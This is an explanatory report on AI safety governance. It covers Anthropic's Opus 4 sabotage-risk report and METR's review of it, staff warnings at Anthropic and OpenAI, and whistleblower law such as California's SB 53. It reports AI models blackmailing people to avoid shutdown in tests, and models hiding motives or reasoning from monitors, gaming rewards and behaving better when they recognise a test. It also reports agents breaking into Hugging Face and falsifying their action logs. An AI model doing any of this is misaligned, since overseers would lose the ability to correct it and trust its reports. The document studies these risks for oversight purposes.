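To check the claim about goals, Anthropic ran more than a dozen kinds of test, and its staff and others spent hundreds of hours interacting with Opus 4. In extreme invented situations, the model sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. It nearly always did this openly, and the testers found no sign of a hidden goal that guided its behaviour elsewhere.

An unreliable model that cannot keep a secret would struggle to carry out a long plot, but it might still do damage with a single action. The authors so also examined nine routes to catastrophe, including hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models and sabotaging decisions inside a major government. For each, they judged how much protection came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, Anthropic's monitoring and other obstacles. They were least able to rule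 out Opus 4 leaking company secrets to harm Anthropic, though they thought this route was the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

### What the reviewers disputed

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. Their team had access to the same information as the authors, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by one of the report's authors, says the team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

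METR began its review on 20 August and went through several drafts with Anthropic. An earlier version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR at least published the earlier count, whereas at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission an objection that leads to a better draft does not appear in the final document.

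| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| The overall risk from Opus 4 is very low | Agree | Anthropic should state which evidence would change the conclusion |
| It is unreliable at very complex tasks | Agree | With very expensive set-ups, it might reliably do hour-long software tasks |
| It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree | Hiding a simple motive may require no written reasoning |
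| It is unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals | Mostly agree | It might recognise tests and behave better in them |

The main dispute was over whether a model could hide a secret motive without revealing it in its written reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model would have to work out how to hide the motive, and that signs of this would very probably appear somewhere in that reasoning. METR replied that hiding a motive could be a trained habit that needs no planning. For example, a model in training might cheat on a task and mention the cheating in its reasoning. If the developer penalises it whenever a monitor notices, the model could learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it. The monitor would see fewer admissions in both cases.

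The same problem affects the evidence about goals. If Opus 4 could recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, it might behave well only during tests. METR thought this "casts meaningful doubt" on Anthropic's argument, but still considered the scenario unlikely, given the record of earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR's remaining significant objection concerned two of the nine routes, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. The authors had rated how complex the actions required for each would be without explaining how they decided. That complexity depends heavily on Anthropic's precautions, and METR pointed out that existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were no precautions.

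Bowman and colleagues wrote that they "largely agree" with both reviews but do not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. They preferred publishing to waiting for consensus. Their announcement does not identify the concerns they rejected, so it is less detailed than the point-by-point answer that an objector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can request.

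### A mistake that the reviewers uncovered

METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception, cheating or similar behaviour. Anthropic initially replied that any such pressure on the model's written reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

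The authors revised the report and attributed the error to "internal miscommunications". They also wrote that Anthropic had moved away from this kind of training in its newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The error is the best evidence for outside review in this case. As with Boeing's simulator result, the company had the information, but it hadn't reached the people relying on the opposite assumption. This could have happened without anyone at Anthropic holding a dissenting finding or trying to hide one.

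For its review, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether their accounts matched those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat and let METR approach other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into different models.

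METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its policy related to sabotage. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't cover an employee who thought the argument was wrong without thinking anyone had broken a rule.

Anthropic could review METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR says it made no changes. Anthropic's own redactions were small, and METR considered them reasonable. Anthropic made the redacted passages available to technical employees generally, which is a useful protection because employees can only object to errors in passages they can read.

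### From a pilot to a policy

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and made risk reports a regular part of it. The policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3 and its updates, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written case about risk | Required for misalignment once a model crosses the AI research threshold | Risk reports covering all deployed models |
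| Outside review | A general promise to seek input from external experts | Required in one narrow case, and possible at the request of Anthropic's trustees |
| Reports of non-compliance | Anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer | More channels, plus informal inquiries |

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve a risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on a "marginal risk assessment", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This assessment estimates how much danger the company adds to what its competitors would create anyway. It seems right to require more senior approval for this argument, because any company in a race could use it to justify almost anything.

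Version 3.0 made outside review compulsory only if a model was "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and if Anthropic also judged the model's risk report to be "significantly redacted". Even an extremely capable model could therefore avoid compulsory review if Anthropic published nearly all of its report. This makes some sense, because outsiders could then criticise the text themselves. But no reader could have found the mistake about training in the draft, and METR found it only by questioning the company.

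Anthropic (2026) records in its change log that version 3.2 partly addressed this in April. The Trust may now request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. The trustees can use these powers well only if they hear about disagreements, and they get their briefings from Anthropic.

Anthropic redacts material that would increase the risk of misuse, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the public benefit of releasing it. It gave these reasons for the redactions in the public version of its 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

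Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, employees could anonymously report possible non-compliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026, Anthropic widened the reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. It published the new rules in March.

An employee can still have a serious objection that is not about non-compliance. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. If an employee thinks the company should pause and the managers disagree, the managers have broken no rule. A procedure for differing opinions, like the one Michael Peck used over Diablo Canyon, would suit that dispute better than a procedure for reporting violations.

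Anthropic has published some of its failures to follow its own rules. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of them hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. It judged the risk minimal. It also extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic should expect some suspicion because it relaxed the rule after breaking it.

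### When the threshold depends on opinion

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

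When tests no longer settle such a question, a company can survey the researchers who use the model every day. Their answers are useful evidence because they see failures that a benchmark misses. But the company can also use the survey to treat dissent as a misunderstanding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it asks 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and four say yes. A manager goes back to those four and explains the threshold more carefully, and three change their minds. They may have misread the question, but all four also know which answer their employer would find convenient. If nobody goes back to the 16 who said no, the follow-up can only lower the count.

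In a fair survey, someone outside the management chain would ask everyone the same follow-up questions. The company would publish the first and revised answers together, with the reasons people gave for changing their minds. Even then, 20 employees of one company are a small and unusual sample, and they may disagree about what a junior researcher's job involves.

Anthropic has since changed the question. Version 3 of its policy describes AI that would compress two years of progress into one, and version 3.1 specifies that this means doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Individual employees are poorly placed to judge this, because a researcher may notice that her own work goes twice as fast without knowing whether the whole field is moving twice as fast.

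### Review after the launch

Anthropic planned to publish the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 shortly after launching the model. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised draft it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised draft, and promised to update its review if the final changes affected its opinion.

METR (2026) received nonpublic evidence, including five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of the internal team's review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was a serious review that could improve the report, but customers were already using the model, so an objection could no longer prevent the launch. In its timing, the review resembled the FDA's published files more than the dispute at Morton Thiokol.

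Anthropic has also widened the scope of its risk reports. A later report that covers Opus 4.6 has sections on a version with reduced refusals and on Claude Gov, a variant for government use, as well as a chapter on the risks of automated research. Readers could not have judged these two versions from the public model's results alone.

In August 2026, Anthropic issued another risk report, covering events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not used it, and recommends that it do so next time. This is good advice because, although the Trust had held this power for only a few months, the pilot had already shown how much outside questions could reveal. Without such questions, the public depends on Anthropic's authors and internal reviewers to disclose any disagreement.

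The blogger also speculates that an unreleased system called "Model 2" could be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release. Public risk reports matter most for unreleased models, because customers and independent researchers cannot test these models.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years working on *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined earlier in 2026. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he feared self-improving AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. He found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but no longer believed that any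 company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

The company did not immediately comment. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not on track to have one.

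Hubinger had also co-written the internal review that endorsed the very low risk rating for Opus 4. The two judgements are compatible, because the pilot concerned one existing model with limited abilities, while Coxon and Hubinger were talking about where the technology was heading. But a company can publish a series of sound reports, each concluding that its present model is acceptable, while its own experts believe the next few models could be disastrous. Someone who reads only the reports might not learn what those experts believe.

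Coxon's objection also does not seem to involve a suppressed test result. He helped build models, and his public argument did not depend on a particular evaluation. He also contradicted little of what Anthropic says in public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned of uncontrolled AI, and in July Amodei and researchers from several companies signed a statement that society might need the option of buying time. Coxon disagreed with the decision to keep building in the meantime, and correcting a risk report could not have resolved that disagreement.

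### What staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could control their most advanced unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two main worries. The first was that rewarding a model for passing tests in training can teach it to game the rewards and get around its restrictions. The second was that models were increasingly hiding their reasoning, and that the most advanced ones gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors.

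IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* cites some sources who described tests in which control had become difficult or at times impossible. Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said a model is not safe just because the company keeps it in-house, and that Anthropic might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had also delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Neither spokesperson disputed the sources' account of the tests in the reported replies. Anthropic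 is right about internal models, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but that makes the staff's concern more urgent.

The claims are hard to assess without names or numbers. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the two workforces, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Their accounts could all describe the same few tests, or tests at only one of the companies. "At times impossible" might refer to one bizarre run or to a regular failure. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't judge whether they ran the tests or heard about them from colleagues. Still, staff have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. More than two dozen sources are also much better evidence than one.

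The claims also bear on the pilot report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was safe partly because it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If newer internal models can give monitors a false explanation, Anthropic cannot use that argument for them. The report had already warned in 2025 that fairly near-future models might be able to subvert many of Anthropic's tests and safeguards, and that the company might have to redesign many of its methods.

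### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded external evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of waiting for it to send them documents. By October 2026, OpenAI had reached the pilot stage with METR and Redwood.

In its 2025 review, METR found the mistake about training by asking a few follow-up questions, but it managed to interview only one employee. Evaluators working in the building could speak to many more, including those who share the worries in the Axios report, and could see results before a launch instead of afterwards. Staff would need to know that their managers could not find out who had said what.

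Limits on what evaluators may discuss could weaken the arrangement. Anthropic's agreement with METR bars discussion of model architecture, the design of the system itself. In a 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do especially large amounts of computation between the words it wrote, where no monitor could read its reasoning. The answer depends partly on the architecture, so an evaluator who cannot discuss it may have to rely on the company's statement.

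## What the law requires of AI developers and which employees it protects

OpenAI and Anthropic adopted most of their dissent channels, risk reports and outside reviews voluntarily, so they can withdraw them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to follow some of these practices. It bans false statements about catastrophic danger and protects certain employees who report such danger, but it does not require a developer to disclose that its staff disagreed.

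### The gap that employees described in 2024

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI. Seven signed by name and six anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) described two obstacles to warning anyone about these risks. Ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements also stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

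Some had faced a third kind of pressure, the *non-disparagement agreement*, which bars people from criticising a former employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, refused to sign a lifelong one when he left OpenAI, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI dropped the agreements after press coverage.

The signatories asked companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. An employer could fairly object that each employee would then decide for themselves when the other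 routes had failed. The signatories partly met this objection by accepting that staff should use the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

Forty-four states protect employees from dismissal for some disclosures in the public interest, but courts have required the employee to identify a specific statute that the employer broke, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous can seldom name such a statute. New York is an exception because its general whistleblower law also covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety.

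Staff did not necessarily know their rights, either. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one AI employee had never heard of any government channel for reporting concerns and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Such a belief can keep someone quiet even if a court would not enforce the agreement.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

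Nearly everything in the Act depends on its definition of *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

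A large developer has five main reporting duties.

| What it must report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | Review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| A transparency report on each new model, with the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments | The public | Before or at release |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models it uses internally | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
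| A critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

A system card can serve as the transparency report. The developer need only summarise its results, and may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

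A large developer must also follow its own framework, which makes previously voluntary commitments legally binding, though the developer still writes them. The Act lists subjects the framework must cover, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside evaluators, but sets no minimum standard for any of them.

The Act forbids frontier developers of any size to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The Act exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected.

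Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million. Lawmakers also removed risk assessments of internal models from the public reports and contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the amendments. The public therefore has no right to see a summary of the risks from an unreleased model, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though the state may receive one.

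### The employees it protects

The special protections in SB 53 cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a model escapes control or someone steals its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt.

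A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act by the developer. They need reasonable cause for their belief but do not have to be right. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not forbid these reports by contract or retaliate against employees who make them.

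Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about them. This requirement goes further than OpenAI's 2025 framework, which leaves it to the directors to ask for reports.

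An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This helps dismissed employees because the employer usually holds the evidence about its own motives. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff.

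How well a whistleblower law protects employees depends partly on how quickly their complaints are handled. Aviation workers have had a federal whistleblower law for years, but the government took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett of Boeing, and another three passed before he gave a deposition, according to Wilson and colleagues.

Luskin (2025) argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the Act covers too few people, since it leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly concern these incidents. She also criticises its unclear remedies and lack of compensatory or punitive damages. Her objection about coverage is the stronger one. An engineer who maintains the test servers may notice an escape before any safety researcher does, as OpenAI's responders did when a shared service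 crashed in July. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53, but that law would not help an engineer who sees a danger but no violation.

### A tester and a system card

Suppose a large developer plans to publish a system card on Friday with the sentence, "The model cannot carry out a major cyberattack without human help." On Tuesday, a tester finishes 50 runs against a simulated electricity company. In four of them, the model takes control of the network unaided. Her team estimates that the same attack on a real company could destroy $2 billion of equipment.

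She is almost certainly a covered employee, because her job is to assess this risk. A marketing colleague who saw the same results would not be covered, nor would a contractor who ran the test with her.

The sentence is not yet a violation, since the company has not published it. The Act protects reports that a developer "has violated" its rules, so until Friday she is safer basing her report on the danger itself. She would say that releasing the model poses a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophic attack, and four successes in 50 runs give her reasonable cause to believe it.

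Once the company publishes, the sentence looks false and concerns catastrophic risk, but whether it is unlawful depends on what the company knew and did. If an expert had checked the four runs and found that a fault in the simulation had left the network's password exposed, the company could argue that it published in good faith and on reasonable grounds. That argument would probably fail if an executive had read her result and ignored it because of the launch date.

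The case is harder if the tester's manager never passes her result on. The executive who approves the safety claim may honestly believe it, and the Act does not specify whose good faith counts in a large organisation. The company would still have to show that it was reasonable to publish the claim without a way of collecting late results. A written answer to the tester would be useful evidence for the company, although the Act doesn't require one.

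The company might also change the sentence to "In most runs, the model failed to complete the attack." The model did fail in 46 of 50 runs, but a reader would not guess that it completed the attack in the other four. The Act bans misleading statements as well as false ones, and the company must summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It would have trouble justifying a summary that left out the four successes.

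The Act protects her whether she tells her manager or reports to the state. She can also use the anonymous channel, but its monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors are too slow for a launch in three days. If only three people have seen the result, she also won't stay anonymous for long. Reporting outside the company to the attorney general is faster. She can probably send the evidence too, because federal trade secret law exempts whistleblowers who give secrets to government officials in confidence. Wilson and colleagues add that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret.

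Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the Act's list, so SB 53's special protections do not appear to cover the conversations for which Mikita Balesni says OpenAI dismissed him, even if his account is entirely right. OpenAI disputes that account.

Suppose instead that the attack would destroy $50 million of equipment and hurt nobody. The risk would no longer be catastrophic under the Act, so the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not apply to the sentence, and the Act would no longer protect her report of danger. She could still report a violation if the company had broken its framework, for instance by skipping a test it had promised to run. Otherwise she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law and name another law that the sentence broke, such as the law against deceiving consumers.

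The single-incident limit also excludes some large harms. A model that gives 10,000 people bad advice in separate conversations may injure far more than 50 of them without causing a catastrophic incident. Had this part of the Act been in force in April 2025, it would not have protected the testers who thought that GPT-4o was "slightly off". The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 would have had a similar difficulty, because her reported concerns were about child safety and an "adult mode".

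### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the Act taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing the model without certain safeguards. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

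OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

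The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones, backed by the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders cannot tell whether those experts agreed with one another.

The dispute shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. If a framework is vague, the company can choose the convenient reading after seeing the test results. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification, but OpenAI would say that it only explained the existing text. Its position would have been stronger if it had settled the meaning before it had a model waiting for release.

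The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the Act requires only that developers adopt a plan, be honest about it and follow it.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, though many people had expected the Act to apply. Mission Local also quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, as saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act.

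The Act's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and only if the evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to this exclusion, but that reading is too broad because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack. A better explanation is that the attack killed and injured nobody and caused no catastrophic loss.

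The attack was arguably reportable anyway. METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had falsified records of their actions, which might count as deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring. The state would also have to find that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow testified 16 days before the two organisations published their report, so he could not have taken it into account.

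Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits of the leading developers' safety practices, and an auditor might have asked about the warning signs in May and June. Under SB 53, developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but do not have to hire any.

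OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. It wanted the law to require tighter cybersecurity and monitoring for serious incidents, such as models breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, head of an AI control company, who thought the costs could shut out smaller competitors but that the protections might also be necessary. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees had asked their executives for monitoring during tests. If the law had required it, they could have reported its absence as a violation.

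California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, both based on older and more general laws.

### Other states, Europe and Congress

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to regulators. It also extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Unlike SB 53's special protections, the directive covers contractors and, in limited circumstances, people who go to the press, for example after the authorities fail to act on a report.

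The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI employees. The main proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. The tester with the $50 million attack would have a good case under that standard. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill, point out that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades and that courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

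| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, special protections | Employees who handle critical-incident risk | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the Act | In force |
| California's general law | Employees | A violation of law | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees | A violation of law, or a serious and specific public danger | In force |
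| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | A breach of the AI Act | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | A substantial and specific danger, a security vulnerability, or a breach of federal AI law | Bill |

Accounts differ on whether the federal bill would protect contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists them among those the bill would protect, while Sayidali and colleagues attribute that protection to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 for the annual defence bill. Both versions would help people like the outside testers whom SB 53 does not cover.

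The bill would also give whistleblowers six years to file a claim and stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration. It offers whistleblowers no financial reward. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The independent review would go beyond what SB 53 requires. An outside reviewer who could interview testers might learn of disagreements that the published results leave out.

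The bill's effect on state law is contentious. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, said the bill would move frontier safety rules from California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and that she might go ahead without him. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in November, so she may not need Republican votes in the House, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

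If Congress replaced SB 53 with a federal law that had weaker whistleblower protections, or none, a tester in California could have fewer rights than she has now. A federal minimum that left stronger state laws in force would avoid this.

### What securities law adds

In July 2024, before any AI-specific law existed, some OpenAI employees filed a complaint under securities law with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to give up whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, according to Wilson and colleagues.

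The employees also argued that safety fell within the SEC's authority because, if OpenAI had broken its public safety commitments, it had misled its investors about something important. This argument does not apply to a company that has made no such commitments. An employee of a reckless developer that promised nothing would therefore have less protection than an employee of a careful one that sometimes fell short of its promises.

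Securities law becomes more useful once a developer's shares trade publicly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or the government. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the SEC and rewards them if their information leads to a successful case. Neither act requires the danger to be catastrophic or the employee to work on safety.

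A listed company must also publish regular reports, which give it more occasions to make claims that its own testers could contradict. Suppose a developer's annual report tells investors, "We release models only after they pass our safety tests," in a year when managers released one that had failed. The statement is false, and investors who lost money could sue. If the report doesn't mention testing at all, the Supreme Court's Macquarie decision bars investors from suing over the silence alone under the main anti-fraud rule.

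The test is still whether investors would care. They would probably care about a failed evaluation that delays the company's most profitable product, but they might not care about one that reveals a danger to the public unless it leads to lawsuits or lost customers. The SEC has brought cases against two investment advisers who exaggerated their use of AI, according to Legal 500. Their claims were about how their businesses worked, which is easier to check than whether a model is safe.

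### No duty to disclose disagreement

None of the provisions described here requires a developer to publish that its own experts disagreed about a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and an honest description of how they manage the risk. A system card that reports the scores accurately and concludes that the model is safe could meet these requirements even if half of the testers thought otherwise. The conclusion would be unlawful only if it were misleading and the developer lacked reasonable grounds for it.

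Federal law has required the FDA to publish drug reviewers' disagreements since 2007, but there is no similar duty for AI. An AI developer's directors may read about a dispute in their quarterly summary of anonymous reports, but SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the state from public records requests. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports to the state, with names removed and figures combined. The public could learn from it how many employees had warned the state, but not which company or model they had warned about.

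## Suits over safety claims that internal findings contradict: Meta and OpenAI

A company with no duty to publish its staff's findings can still be liable for a safety claim that those findings contradict. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million, partly for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. In November, California sued OpenAI over its assurances about how it tested its models. Both states relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which predate social media and AI.

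### What a state must prove

Every US state has a law against deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can usually enforce it without showing that a customer lost money. The state has to show that the company said something in the course of business that was likely to mislead people. A half-truth can be enough. As in ordinary civil cases, the state must prove that its claim is more likely than not to be true.

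States differ on whether they require intent. New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act covers misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly", but courts also treat a company as knowing if it would have found the truth with reasonable diligence. Only wilful violations carry penalties of up to $5,000 each (Washington Examiner, *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico*, 2026). The Act separately bans "unconscionable" practices, which take grossly unfair advantage of people's inexperience or lack of ability.

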